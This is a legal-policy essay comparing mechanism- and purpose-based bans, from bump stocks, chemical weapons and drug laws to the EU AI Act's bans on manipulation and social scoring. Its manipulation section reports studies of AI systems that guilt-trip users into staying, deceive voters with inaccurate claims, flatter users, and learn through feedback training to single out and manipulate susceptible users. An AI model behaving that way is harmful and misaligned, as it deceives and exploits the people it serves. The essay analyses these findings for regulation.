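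In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that a rifle fitted with a bump stock is not a machine gun. Justice Thomas reasoned for the majority that the trigger has to reset before every shot, so each shot is a separate "function of the trigger". He also considered the firing not automatic, because the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward. He added that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire but had not.

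Sotomayor, who had written the opinion against Duguid, dissented. She read "function of the trigger" as the shooter's action, a single pull after which the gun keeps firing. The president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934, had explained it as a single pull. The justices disagreed about whether the phrase named a mechanism or a function. A drafter who wants to regulate function should say so explicitly, because courts may well read an ambiguous phrase as referring to the mechanism.

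Justice Alito, who voted with the majority, acknowledged the drawback. He had little doubt that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but he thought the text was clear and said Congress could amend it.

A definition based on the rate of fire a weapon can reach in skilled hands might have banned ordinary semi-automatic rifles. As the majority noted, a shooter can fire an unmodified rifle as fast as a modified one, for example by hooking the trigger finger through a belt loop to hold it still. In 2017, some members of Congress proposed a better definition, which would have banned devices designed "to accelerate the rate of fire" of a semi-automatic rifle. It defined the accessory by its function and did not cover the rifle itself, but neither the bill nor its successors passed.

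This record counts against Paul Ohm's argument that naming a technology is healthy because it forces legislators to revisit the law. Congress has not updated the autodialer definition since 1991, and bills on bump stocks have stalled repeatedly. The EU has done better so far, adding to Article 5 within two years of the AI Act's entry into force. But how well a technique-based ban works depends on the legislature's willingness to revise it, which nobody can be sure of when the law passes.

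What happened to the owners in this case is also the best evidence for narrow definitions. Someone who bought a bump stock in the spring of 2017 could rely on a series of official rulings. The following year, the agency that issued them threatened that person with prosecution, although Congress had not changed the statute. A majority of the appeals court's judges found the definition at least ambiguous and applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. A company would have a similar grievance if it faced a fine of 7% of its turnover because a regulator had stretched an old term to cover a new technique.

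### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members, avoids choosing between mechanism and purpose by having two layers. The first is a ban by purpose. Article II's definition of chemical weapons includes all "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It covers any chemical intended for use as a poison, including those not yet invented, and lets industry use toxic chemicals for other purposes.

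The second layer is an annex with three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses. The schedules determine what members have to declare and what inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may check, but not what is illegal. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1. Listing specific chemicals gives inspectors something they can test for, since they can't directly observe what a chemical is meant to be used for.

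The Novichoks, several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s, tested both layers of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations, partly to protect intelligence sources and partly to avoid publicizing a new class of poisons. The treaty took effect in 1997 without them on any schedule.

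In March 2018 someone used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent. A few months later Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement. The treaty's purpose ban already covered the attack, so it was a violation without any amendment.

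The lists, by contrast, had to be amended. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two Novichok families to Schedule 1. Russia objected and submitted a rival proposal. In November 2019, after Russia had dropped the most disputed part of its text, the members adopted both proposals by consensus. The new entries took effect in June 2020, the first change to the schedule in 23 years. According to the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021), the change took effect eight months later in Canada, even though it was one of the sponsors.

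Until then, the strict rules on declaring and inspecting Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to Novichoks. The delay also had a lasting effect, because members don't have to declare facilities they dismantled before the amendment took effect. Former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks came from an institute at Shikhany. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute.

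The new entries share a weakness of technique-based definitions. Two cover whole families of molecules, but a third names a single compound, so a chemist could make a close relative that isn't on the list. Costanzi and Koblentz call such gaps dangerous loopholes and want the members to list the whole family and another Novichok family that the amendment left out. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, is more sceptical of using lists to implement a general prohibition. He suggests that the members reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion itself, presumably so that nobody mistakes the schedules for the whole ban.

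The wording of the chemical weapons ban worked well because it made any chemical illegal as a weapon, even one missing from the list. Bump stocks, by contrast, were legal because they fell outside the definition of a machine gun. The chemical weapons ban was less successful on enforcement. Its members updated the list only after the Salisbury poisoning, which the ban had not prevented.

### New psychoactive drugs

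Governments have mostly banned drugs by listing chemical structures, so chemists can often evade a ban by changing a few atoms while keeping the drug's effect. In April 2010, Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone and a group of related compounds. Sellers switched to naphyrone, which fell outside the group, and the government banned it that July.

The 1986 US analogue law covers a substance intended for human consumption if its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on the two strictest schedules and it has, or the seller claims it has, a similar or stronger effect. Chemists have no agreed measure of how similar two molecules are. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado heard experts disagree about a drug called AET and held the law unconstitutionally vague as applied to it. Other courts have upheld the law, and in *McFadden v. United States* (2015)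 the Supreme Court limited its unfairness by requiring prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew either that the substance was illegal or what features made it an analogue.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 goes further by defining substances by their effect instead of their chemical structure. It bans the production and supply, though not ordinary possession, of any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect" in a person who consumes it. The effect must come from stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. This definition is broad enough to cover tea and beer, so the Act still needs a list of what is allowed, which includes caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. The word "capable" makes the definition a capability threshold, because prosecutors need not show that anyone took the drug.

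The Home Office reviewed the Act in November 2018. It found that open sale had largely ended, with hundreds of shops closing or dropping the products, and that use had fallen among adults overall. However, street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and synthetic cannabinoids remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The Home Office could not determine how much of the change was due to the Act. Still, no shop appears to have found a molecule that escaped the Act's definition, whereas under the old lists the shops' business had depended on selling unlisted molecules.

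The disputes were instead about what the definition exempted. Two prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed in 2017 on the argument that the gas was an exempt medicine, since hospitals use it as an anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument later that year in *R v Chapman*, because canisters sold for parties are not medicine. The same gas can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what the seller supplies it for, much as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2023 the government made possession for recreational use a crime by adding nitrous oxide to the ordinary list of controlled drugs, against the advice of its advisory council.

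Alkyl nitrites, or "poppers", caused the opposite problem. They relax blood vessels, which in turn causes a head rush. The advisory council concluded in 2016 that such an indirect effect fell outside the Act, and ministers accepted this. Two years later, in *R v Rochester*, a case about nitrous oxide, the Court of Appeal held that indirect effects count too. This made the legal status of poppers doubtful again, and ministers asked the council to consider an express exemption. The Act's definition had kept up with new molecules, but it left shopkeepers unsure about a product that had been on sale for decades.

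### Fixed substances and changeable models

A two-layer ban is the most promising of these designs for AI. A statute could forbid a use by its purpose, and a regulator could keep a list of systems that developers must register and open to inspection. The regulator could add systems to the list without changing the ban. Companies would know in advance which systems they had to register, and redesigning a system would not make a forbidden use legal.

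However, the list would be much harder to write than a schedule of chemicals. Sarin always has the same molecular structure, so a test that identifies it in one laboratory will work in any other. A customer can retrain an AI model, remove its refusals or connect it to a face database, after which earlier test results no longer describe the system. A list of named models would also go out of date sooner than a list of chemicals, because developers replace models every few months. The entries would have to describe types of system or results on a test, which brings back the difficulties of capability thresholds.

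Purpose is also harder to establish with AI. Chemical and drug laws can rely on it because somebody holds a particular batch for a particular reason, and the amount is often a clue. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts laboratories from its declaration rules if they make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine. A court can likewise examine the purpose of the landlord who ranks his tenants with a chatbot. But the chatbot's provider serves millions of customers with different purposes from one model, and copying that model costs almost nothing, so quantity doesn't reveal a bad purpose.

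## The ban on manipulation

A ban on manipulation can hardly avoid addressing purpose, because most people would say that a manipulator must have one. The Commission's first draft of Article 5(1)(a) accordingly required an aim to distort someone's behaviour. Before the AI Act passed, legislators made that aim optional, widened the list of techniques, and changed the kind of harm that counts.

### How the wording changed

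The 2021 proposal banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to materially distort behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Point (b) had the same conditions of intent and harm, but it specified people made vulnerable by age or disability as the victims instead of specifying a technique.

In briefings, the Commission illustrated point (a) with an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, using AI to find the most effective frequency. For point (b), it described a talking doll that leads a child into increasingly dangerous games. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought both examples "border on the fantastical".

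Both civil society groups and technology companies criticised the word "subliminal". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), a stimulus is subliminal only if it lasts less than about 50 milliseconds, so a ban on subliminal techniques would exclude nearly everything AI systems do. Suppose sensors work out from someone's water bottle that he is thirsty, and a system then shows him a Coca-Cola advertisement. The advertisement isn't subliminal, because he consciously sees it, even if he doesn't know why it appeared at that moment. The institute wanted the ban to cover any manipulative technique, as did the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* also recommended deleting the word. Google and Facebook complained that it was unclear.

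The Center for Data Innovation's *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* (2022) objected for a different reason, arguing that subliminal stimuli can at best prompt people to do what they already intended and that EU broadcasting law already bans them in advertising. The science supports the first claim. In 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, claimed to have raised a cinema's popcorn sales by 57.7% by flashing messages during a film, but other researchers have repeatedly challenged his results. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, reviewed the later research and found no concrete evidence that any AI system had yet manipulated people subliminally. The Commission had therefore based its first ban on a technique with doubtful effects and no known use in AI systems.

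Other critics objected to the remaining conditions. The European consumer organisation BEUC wanted to delete "in order to", because the phrase required proof of intent and AI could manipulate people without anyone intending it. BEUC also wanted the ban to cover economic harm, and the Future of Life Institute wanted it to cover harm to society, such as damage to elections. In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) proposed counting lost time and the loss of an unmanipulated opinion as harms. European Digital Rights and Amnesty International considered the list of vulnerabilities in point (b) too short.

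The Council and the Parliament each accepted some of this:

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique in (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As Parliament |
| Intent or effect | "In order to" distort behaviour | Objective or effect | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Impaired decision in (a) | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
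| Harm | Physical or psychological, if likely | Physical or psychological, if reasonably likely | Significant, if likely | Significant, if reasonably likely |
| Vulnerabilities in (b) | Age, disability | Adds social or economic situation | Adds that and personality traits | As Council |

The Future of Privacy Forum credits the Parliament with adding the "effect" wording and making people's social or economic situation a recognized vulnerability, but the Council had agreed to both six months earlier. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) lists the new vulnerability among its main changes. It gives no reason for the "effect" wording, although that wording does what BEUC had asked.

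The preamble also changed, as Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) shows by setting the versions side by side. The Commission's text referred to systems "intended to distort human behaviour". The Council's version extended to influences that people notice but are "not able to control or resist". It also protected "common and legitimate commercial practices", a reassurance to advertisers that remains in the final preamble.

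The Parliament added techniques to the ban, which gave critics of the term "subliminal" most of what they wanted. Its harm condition was a compromise that allowed financial loss to count but required the harm to be significant. The Parliament took the requirement that a person's decision be impaired from EU consumer law, where materially distorting a consumer's behaviour means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.

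### What manipulation is

The Act defines none of its three kinds of technique, and philosophers disagree about the central one. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius use an account with four necessary conditions. A manipulator must intentionally and covertly use another person's decision-making, to further the manipulator's own ends, by exploiting a vulnerability. On this account, manipulation cannot be unintended. They point out that the 2021 draft included most of these conditions but replaced the manipulator's gain with harm to the victim. But a salesman who tricks a customer into a harmless purchase still manipulates her.

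The Future of Life Institute draws a looser description from the philosopher Robert Noggle, in which manipulation bypasses or weakens deliberation, relies on trickery or pressure, and generally disregards the target's interests. The pressure can be open. Someone who says "if you loved me you'd stay" is manipulating openly, which is hard to explain with the four-condition account.

Several researchers wrote definitions specifically for the Act. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023), a paper funded by Huawei, starts from the usual scientific meaning, a stimulus strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to notice. It then proposes a much broader definition, under which a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions or beliefs.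 The paper mentions an experiment in which Facebook users who saw make-up advertisements written to suit their predicted personality bought 50% more than users who saw untargeted ones. The users saw the advertisements but did not know about the tailoring, so the technique meets the broader definition.

It also covers many other kinds of influence, such as a good anecdote, since few people know why one moves them. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that only methods with predictable results count as techniques, and that companies may use them freely if no harm is likely. Whether a technique is banned then depends mostly on whether it is likely to cause harm.

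Zhong and colleagues separate the other two terms more sharply. Manipulation distorts the form of a judgement, and deception distorts its content by supplying false information. A chatbot that invents a plane crash to sell travel insurance deceives its customer. If it instead describes ten real crashes so vividly that flying seems far more dangerous than it is, it manipulates him. This proposal is the most usable, because an investigator can begin by checking whether the claims are true.

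*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) defines manipulative techniques by incentives, intent and covertness. It also defines an "informed decision" as one made with comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and no manipulation. The last condition makes the definition circular when applied to Article 5, because the Act identifies banned manipulation partly by whether it impairs informed decisions.

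### The conditions in force

A regulator who wants to apply the final version of point (a) has to establish all of the following:

| Condition | Kind |
|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The regulated act |
| The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Technique, with a trace of intent in "purposefully" |
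| The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour | Intent or effect |
| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | Effect |
| They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Effect |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Effect |

Point (b) requires the exploitation of a vulnerability instead of the use of a technique, and it does not require an impaired decision. The European Commission explains this omission by saying that vulnerable people are already less able to make informed decisions. The Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

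Proof of intent is therefore of limited use to a regulator. An email from a manager ordering engineers to "hook" customers would establish the objective, but the regulator would still have to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. A company can also be liable without such an email.

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion by asking whether the influence is open and serves both sides, whether people have consented, and whether the system complies with other laws such as the GDPR. A customer service system that openly reads callers' emotions to help them counts as lawful persuasion. A system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy is manipulative.

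These tests can conflict. An honest campaigner may argue openly for something that benefits only her own side. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which is covert but good for them. It places the chatbot outside the ban because significant harm is unlikely. In another of its examples, an app teaches a language using subliminal techniques that its users have agreed to, and the Commission says this is not manipulation. Because subliminal techniques can be lawful, identifying the technique is not enough to show that a system is prohibited.

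### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale of 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, and training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive combination moved people by almost 16 points.

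The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments on real elections. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles shifted opposition voters by around 10 points. Chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts.

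Suppose a political party openly offers voters a chatbot tuned in this way. Its technique is not subliminal in the ordinary sense, because voters read every claim. Whether it is deceptive depends on the errors. The Commission would usually excuse a chatbot that gets facts wrong by accident if the provider warns users and builds in safeguards, but it makes an exception for sensitive contexts such as elections. A party whose chatbot gets three claims in ten wrong could not easily rely on that excuse.

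If the party corrects every false claim, the case becomes much harder. The Commission cites a Court of Justice ruling in consumer law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. Making twenty true but one-sided claims in ten minutes, more than anyone could check, might qualify as manipulation, but campaign leaflets are one-sided too. The experiments can't settle the question because they measure how much people's views changed, not whether their ability to decide was impaired, and voters also change their minds when they learn something important.

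The harm condition is clearly not met. The Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which harm to society may compound, and requires the effects on individuals to be significant. A voter who now prefers another candidate has suffered none of these harms. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly notes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. The same chatbot could easily meet the condition if it sold unsuitable loans.

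The Future of Life Institute's proposal on societal harm would have closed this gap. But leaving it open is defensible, because closing it would require a regulator to decide which political arguments damage democracy, and governments would be tempted to find that their opponents' arguments do. The EU deals with political advertising in a separate regulation, which relies on transparency and on consent to targeting.

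### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps responded to 1,200 farewells. Roughly 40% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. One of the six, a wellness app, used none of these tactics, so the behaviour is avoidable.

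The researchers then tried the tactics on 3,300 American adults. People who received a manipulative reply sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as those who received a neutral one. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

The technique condition is easier to meet here. Noggle counts guilt as a standard form of manipulation, and an open appeal to guilt can still qualify because the Act's preamble includes influence that people notice but cannot resist. An angry user who stays to argue may still be able to resist. The behaviour also changes in the way the Act describes, since someone who had decided to leave stays.

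Harm is again the difficulty. Losing a few more minutes to chat is trivial, unless lost time itself counts as harm, as Franklin and colleagues proposed. The effect may build up over months, and the preamble allows for harm that accumulates, but the evidence is thin. In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues (2025), with 981 people using ChatGPT, those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so the trial can't show whether heavy use caused loneliness or resulted from it.

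The Commission's examples show how much the ban depends on the likelihood of serious harm. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, may breach the ban. Another that uses human-like design and emotional cues to keep people engaged is lawful because serious harm is unlikely. The two could run on the same software, so a provider deciding whether to launch would have to predict its users' mental health.

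Point (b) is more promising for children, whom the Commission describes as especially prone to forming attachments to AI. It does little to protect lonely adults, who are presumably among the most eager customers. The Commission says that loneliness is not a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone may experience it, and addresses its exploitation under point (a) instead.

### Manipulation that nobody designed

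Developers often train language models on feedback, which rewards answers that people like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users who could be swayed, and the models learned to manipulate them. One advised a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with almost everyone else.

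The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that such training can produce manipulation but not how often it does. A milder case involved real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' ratings.

The Commission reads "purposefully" to cover techniques that "objectively aim" to control behaviour in ways that undermine free choice. It says that a system may itself deploy such techniques after learning them from its training data or from human feedback, even if no person intended it to, and that the "objective" of distorting behaviour may be the system's own. It therefore disagrees with the argument a company in OpenAI's position would make, that its model was not "purposefully" manipulative because nobody set out to make it flatter users.

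This reading makes the ban far more useful against modern AI, but a court might not accept it. "Purposefully" ordinarily implies that someone intended the result. The Commission also says that Article 5 should be interpreted narrowly because its fines are so high, which weighs against a broad reading of the term. A court that preferred the ordinary meaning could still apply the ban to learned deception, since the Commission treats "deceptive" as a separate technique to which "purposefully" doesn't apply.

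The Commission also exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the provider took appropriate measures against reasonably likely significant harm. It does not explain how to tell incidental behaviour from learned behaviour. It would be sensible to exempt an isolated bad answer but not a pattern that training reinforced because it earned approval. The models that Williams and colleagues trained would then not be exempt, but an inspector might miss their manipulation because a test on typical users would not reveal it. The Commission's usual benchmark is the "average" person in the affected group, though it allows authorities to consider particular individuals where manipulation is highly personalised. Authorities would have to do so for a model that singles out 2% of its users.

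On the Commission's reading, such a case ultimately depends on whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen significant harm and what it did to prevent it. This is close to the test for negligence, which compares the provider's conduct with that of a careful company, regardless of what the provider intended.

### Texas and the case for intent

Texas chose the opposite approach. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025 and in effect since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to" incite or encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. An earlier bill, filed in December 2024, used wording close to the EU's, including "objective or the effect", but the legislature passed the narrower version. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation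 before facing a penalty.

The Texas provision names no technique and requires neither an impaired decision nor actual harm. It requires intent instead, so a chatbot built to encourage suicide breaks the law even if every user ignores it. The wording should still apply as techniques change, but it covers little. It doesn't cover the party's chatbot or the clinging companion. Nor does it cover the advice to take methamphetamine, which encourages a crime, because no developer intended it.

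Supporters of an intent test have a good argument from fair notice. When a developer releases a product, it knows its own aims but can't know every effect the product will have on millions of people. Under the EU's wording, those effects can make a lawful product prohibited even if the software hasn't changed. Bermúdez and colleagues describe the worry in industry that a broad reading would discourage useful products, because companies would have to check every system that influences people's decisions or risk a fine based on worldwide turnover. The four-condition account of manipulation also supports Texas's intent test, because it treats someone who accidentally distorts another person's choices as careless rather than manipulative.

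The most common objection is that intent is hard to prove. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that many vendors would admit to intending manipulation, and companies rarely need to state such an aim even in private. A companion app can test several farewell messages, keep whichever holds users longest, and end up making users feel guilty for leaving without anyone having chosen that tactic. A court could infer intent if managers saw the messages and kept them, but it would have more trouble if they looked only at the retention figures.

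Learned behaviour raises a deeper objection to an intent test, one that better evidence would not resolve. The regulator could read every email at the company and find that its staff sincerely wanted a helpful assistant. The test would then leave users unprotected, however bad the effects, at least until someone told the company what its model was doing. Cohen (2023) argues that lawmakers need new frameworks suited to machine learning's capabilities for manipulation. A test that depends on a human manipulator seems poorly suited to those capabilities.

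The argument from fair notice is strongest against heavy fines and much weaker against an order to fix or withdraw a product. A company that learns its model is manipulating people has no good claim to keep selling it, whatever the company originally intended. The EU's law allows for this distinction. Article 5 can apply without intent, while Article 99 requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent.

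## The ban on social scoring

Point (a) of Article 5 lists kinds of manipulative technique, but point (c), on social scoring, names no technique. It defines the banned practice by what a system does, rating people on their behaviour or personal traits, and by how the rating affects them. This makes it the most function-based of the eight original bans. But banks, insurers, employers and benefit offices routinely rate people too, so the ban depends on a few adjectives to separate social scoring from everyday assessment.

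### What China's system is and is not

Journalists covering the negotiations explained the ban by pointing to China. Central European Times (2021) cited China as an example of a country that judges citizens' behaviour and trustworthiness, and European Business Review called social scoring "a pervasive population control system employed in parts of China". In the popular account of the Chinese system, AI watches every citizen and gives each a single score that decides whether they can travel, borrow or find work.

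Researchers who have studied the Chinese rules, including Vincent Brussee of the German think tank MERICS and Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, found no such score. The "social credit system" that the government planned in 2014 is a loose collection of registers and blacklists run by different agencies, and much of it concerns whether companies obey regulations. The best-known list of individuals is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who could pay a court judgment but haven't. People on it can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have also experimented with points. In Rongcheng, residents started with 1,000 points, and officials added points for things like volunteering and deducted them for things like traffic offences. In 2019 the national planning agency said that cities could use such scores to reward people but not to punish them.

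China's actual system is still objectionable in places. It deliberately carries penalties from one part of life into another, so that a man who ignores a judgment over a business debt can't take a high-speed train to see his parents. The EU's ban addresses that principle by referring to "unrelated" contexts, but it applies only to AI systems and so may not cover China's methods. A court can list people who ignore its judgments without AI, and officials can add up points by hand. An EU government could probably copy either practice without breaching Article 5, though other laws might well stop it.

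### How the wording changed

The ban in the Commission's 2021 proposal covered only public authorities and those acting on their behalf. It would have barred them from using AI to evaluate or classify people's "trustworthiness" over time if the score led to people being treated badly in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that was unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour.

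The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected within two months. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called for a ban on "any type of social scoring" and pointed out that social media and cloud companies can also score people. It criticised the "vague wording" in the descriptions of bad treatment, and warned that such limits could make Article 5 "meaningless in practice". ETSI's *Comments on the European Proposal for the AI Regulation*, a contribution to a European standards body, asked how anyone would determine what was "unjustified or disproportionate", and whether organisations such as credit bureaus would be exempt.

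The legislators extended the ban to private companies but left it vague. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) made this change that November, and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* lists it among the Council's main changes to Article 5. The Parliament's negotiators later did the same. Texas, by contrast, limits its ban on social scoring to government agencies. The EU legislators also removed the word "trustworthiness", so a credit agency can no longer argue that it measures only the ability to pay. The final text covers any evaluation or classification of individuals or groups, and adds "inferred" characteristics to the known and predicted ones.

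Central European Times reported that changes to this ban could deeply affect lending and insurance. But the compromise also added a sentence to the preamble to protect lawful evaluation for specific purposes, and a version of that sentence remains in the Act. The compromise would also have exempted general-purpose AI systems, so none of the Act's requirements would have applied to selling or using one. If that exemption had survived, anyone could have avoided the ban by scoring people with a general-purpose system such as a chatbot.

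### The conditions in force

Under the final version of point (c), all of the following must be true:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time".
- It relies on their social behaviour or on their personal or personality characteristics.
- The resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment.
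- The treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, or both.

Most of the ban's conditions are easy to meet. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, address and type of car. Unfavourable treatment doesn't have to cause harm, so an extra inspection is enough. Even rewards may count, because they leave everyone else worse off by comparison, so China's 2019 restriction would not necessarily comply with the EU ban.

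The phrase "over a certain period of time" is less clear. The statute seems to require that the evaluation itself continue over time, but the Commission asks whether the data cover a period. It reads the phrase as excluding a single rating based on one specific setting. Recital 31 of the EU AI Act similarly refers to "multiple data points" about behaviour in "multiple contexts".

The Commission expects companies and agencies to show inspectors that their scoring is legitimate, partly by disclosing where the data came from. That would greatly help regulators, but Article 5 doesn't itself reverse the burden of proof, so a court might refuse to uphold a large fine that relies on this expectation.

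The hardest condition is the one about context and proportion. The Commission explains it mostly through examples:

| Field | Likely to breach the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Deciding on a housing loan from unrelated personal characteristics | Scoring customers on income, expenses and other finances, within consumer law |
| Insurance | Pricing life insurance from bank data on spending | Raising a driver's premium, in proportion, for speeding that a device in the car recorded |
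| Benefits | Estimating fraud from a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media | Estimating fraud from lawfully collected data that bear on the benefit |
| Refugee camps | Using cameras and sensors to predict who will abscond | Using behaviour in the camp to decide on resettlement |
| Everyday conduct | Withdrawing benefits over late library books and too little volunteering | Offering faster refunds to shoppers who rarely return goods |

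The Commission applies "unrelated" mainly by asking whether the data are relevant to the purpose of the score. This test is awkward for machine learning, which selects data because they predict something. Suppose that claimants without an internet connection made more false declarations. Having internet access would then be statistically relevant, yet the Commission repeatedly gives it as an example of irrelevant data because it has no "apparent connection" with fraud. The Commission evidently wants a reason that a person can understand, which protects people from penalties based on coincidence. But people will disagree about which connections are apparent. A life insurer could say that a customer's spending on cigarettes is obviously connected with how long he will live.

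"Disproportionate" has a similar problem, because the Commission measures proportion in two ways. It compares the driver's premium with the risk of an accident, but it compares the loss of benefits with how serious the misbehaviour was. These measures can give different results for the same conduct, since returning library books late might predict unpaid taxes quite well and still be trivial.

### Credit scoring and the SCHUFA ruling

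Credit scoring is easier to judge than most scoring because another law specifies which data are relevant. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess borrowers on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It forbids them from using sensitive data, such as health or religion, or obtaining information from social networks. A lender that complies with the directive is unlikely to breach Article 5.

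Often, however, one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan. The Court of Justice addressed this in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. The court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would have had little protection, because the agency would not have counted as making a decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

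The Commission applies similar reasoning to Article 5. An agency's score can lead to unfavourable treatment even if someone else acts on it, and the score need not be the only cause as long as it plays "a sufficiently important role". Both the agency and the lender could therefore breach the ban. But the ruling settles only when a score counts as a decision, not which data make a score unfair.

The Future of Privacy Forum points to a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the guidelines do not cite. The court held in that case that people can demand meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind an automated score. Someone who suspects that an agency used unrelated data could use this right to find out.

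### Scoring people for welfare fraud

The Dutch tax administration used risk profiling to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and wrongly ordered thousands of families to repay large sums. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Commission gives a closely similar example, in which an authority profiles parents by income, dual nationality and social behaviour, labels some as grossly negligent, stops their benefits and denies them normal repayment terms. The Commission considers this treatment both disproportionate and unrelated to the context the data came from.

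Dutch institutions dealt with scoring systems under older laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the data protection authority found that the tax administration's register of suspected fraud had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that combined government databases to flag people for investigation, because it violated the right to private life. The court stopped SyRI even though it had its own statute, so passing a law to authorise a scoring system isn't enough to make it lawful.

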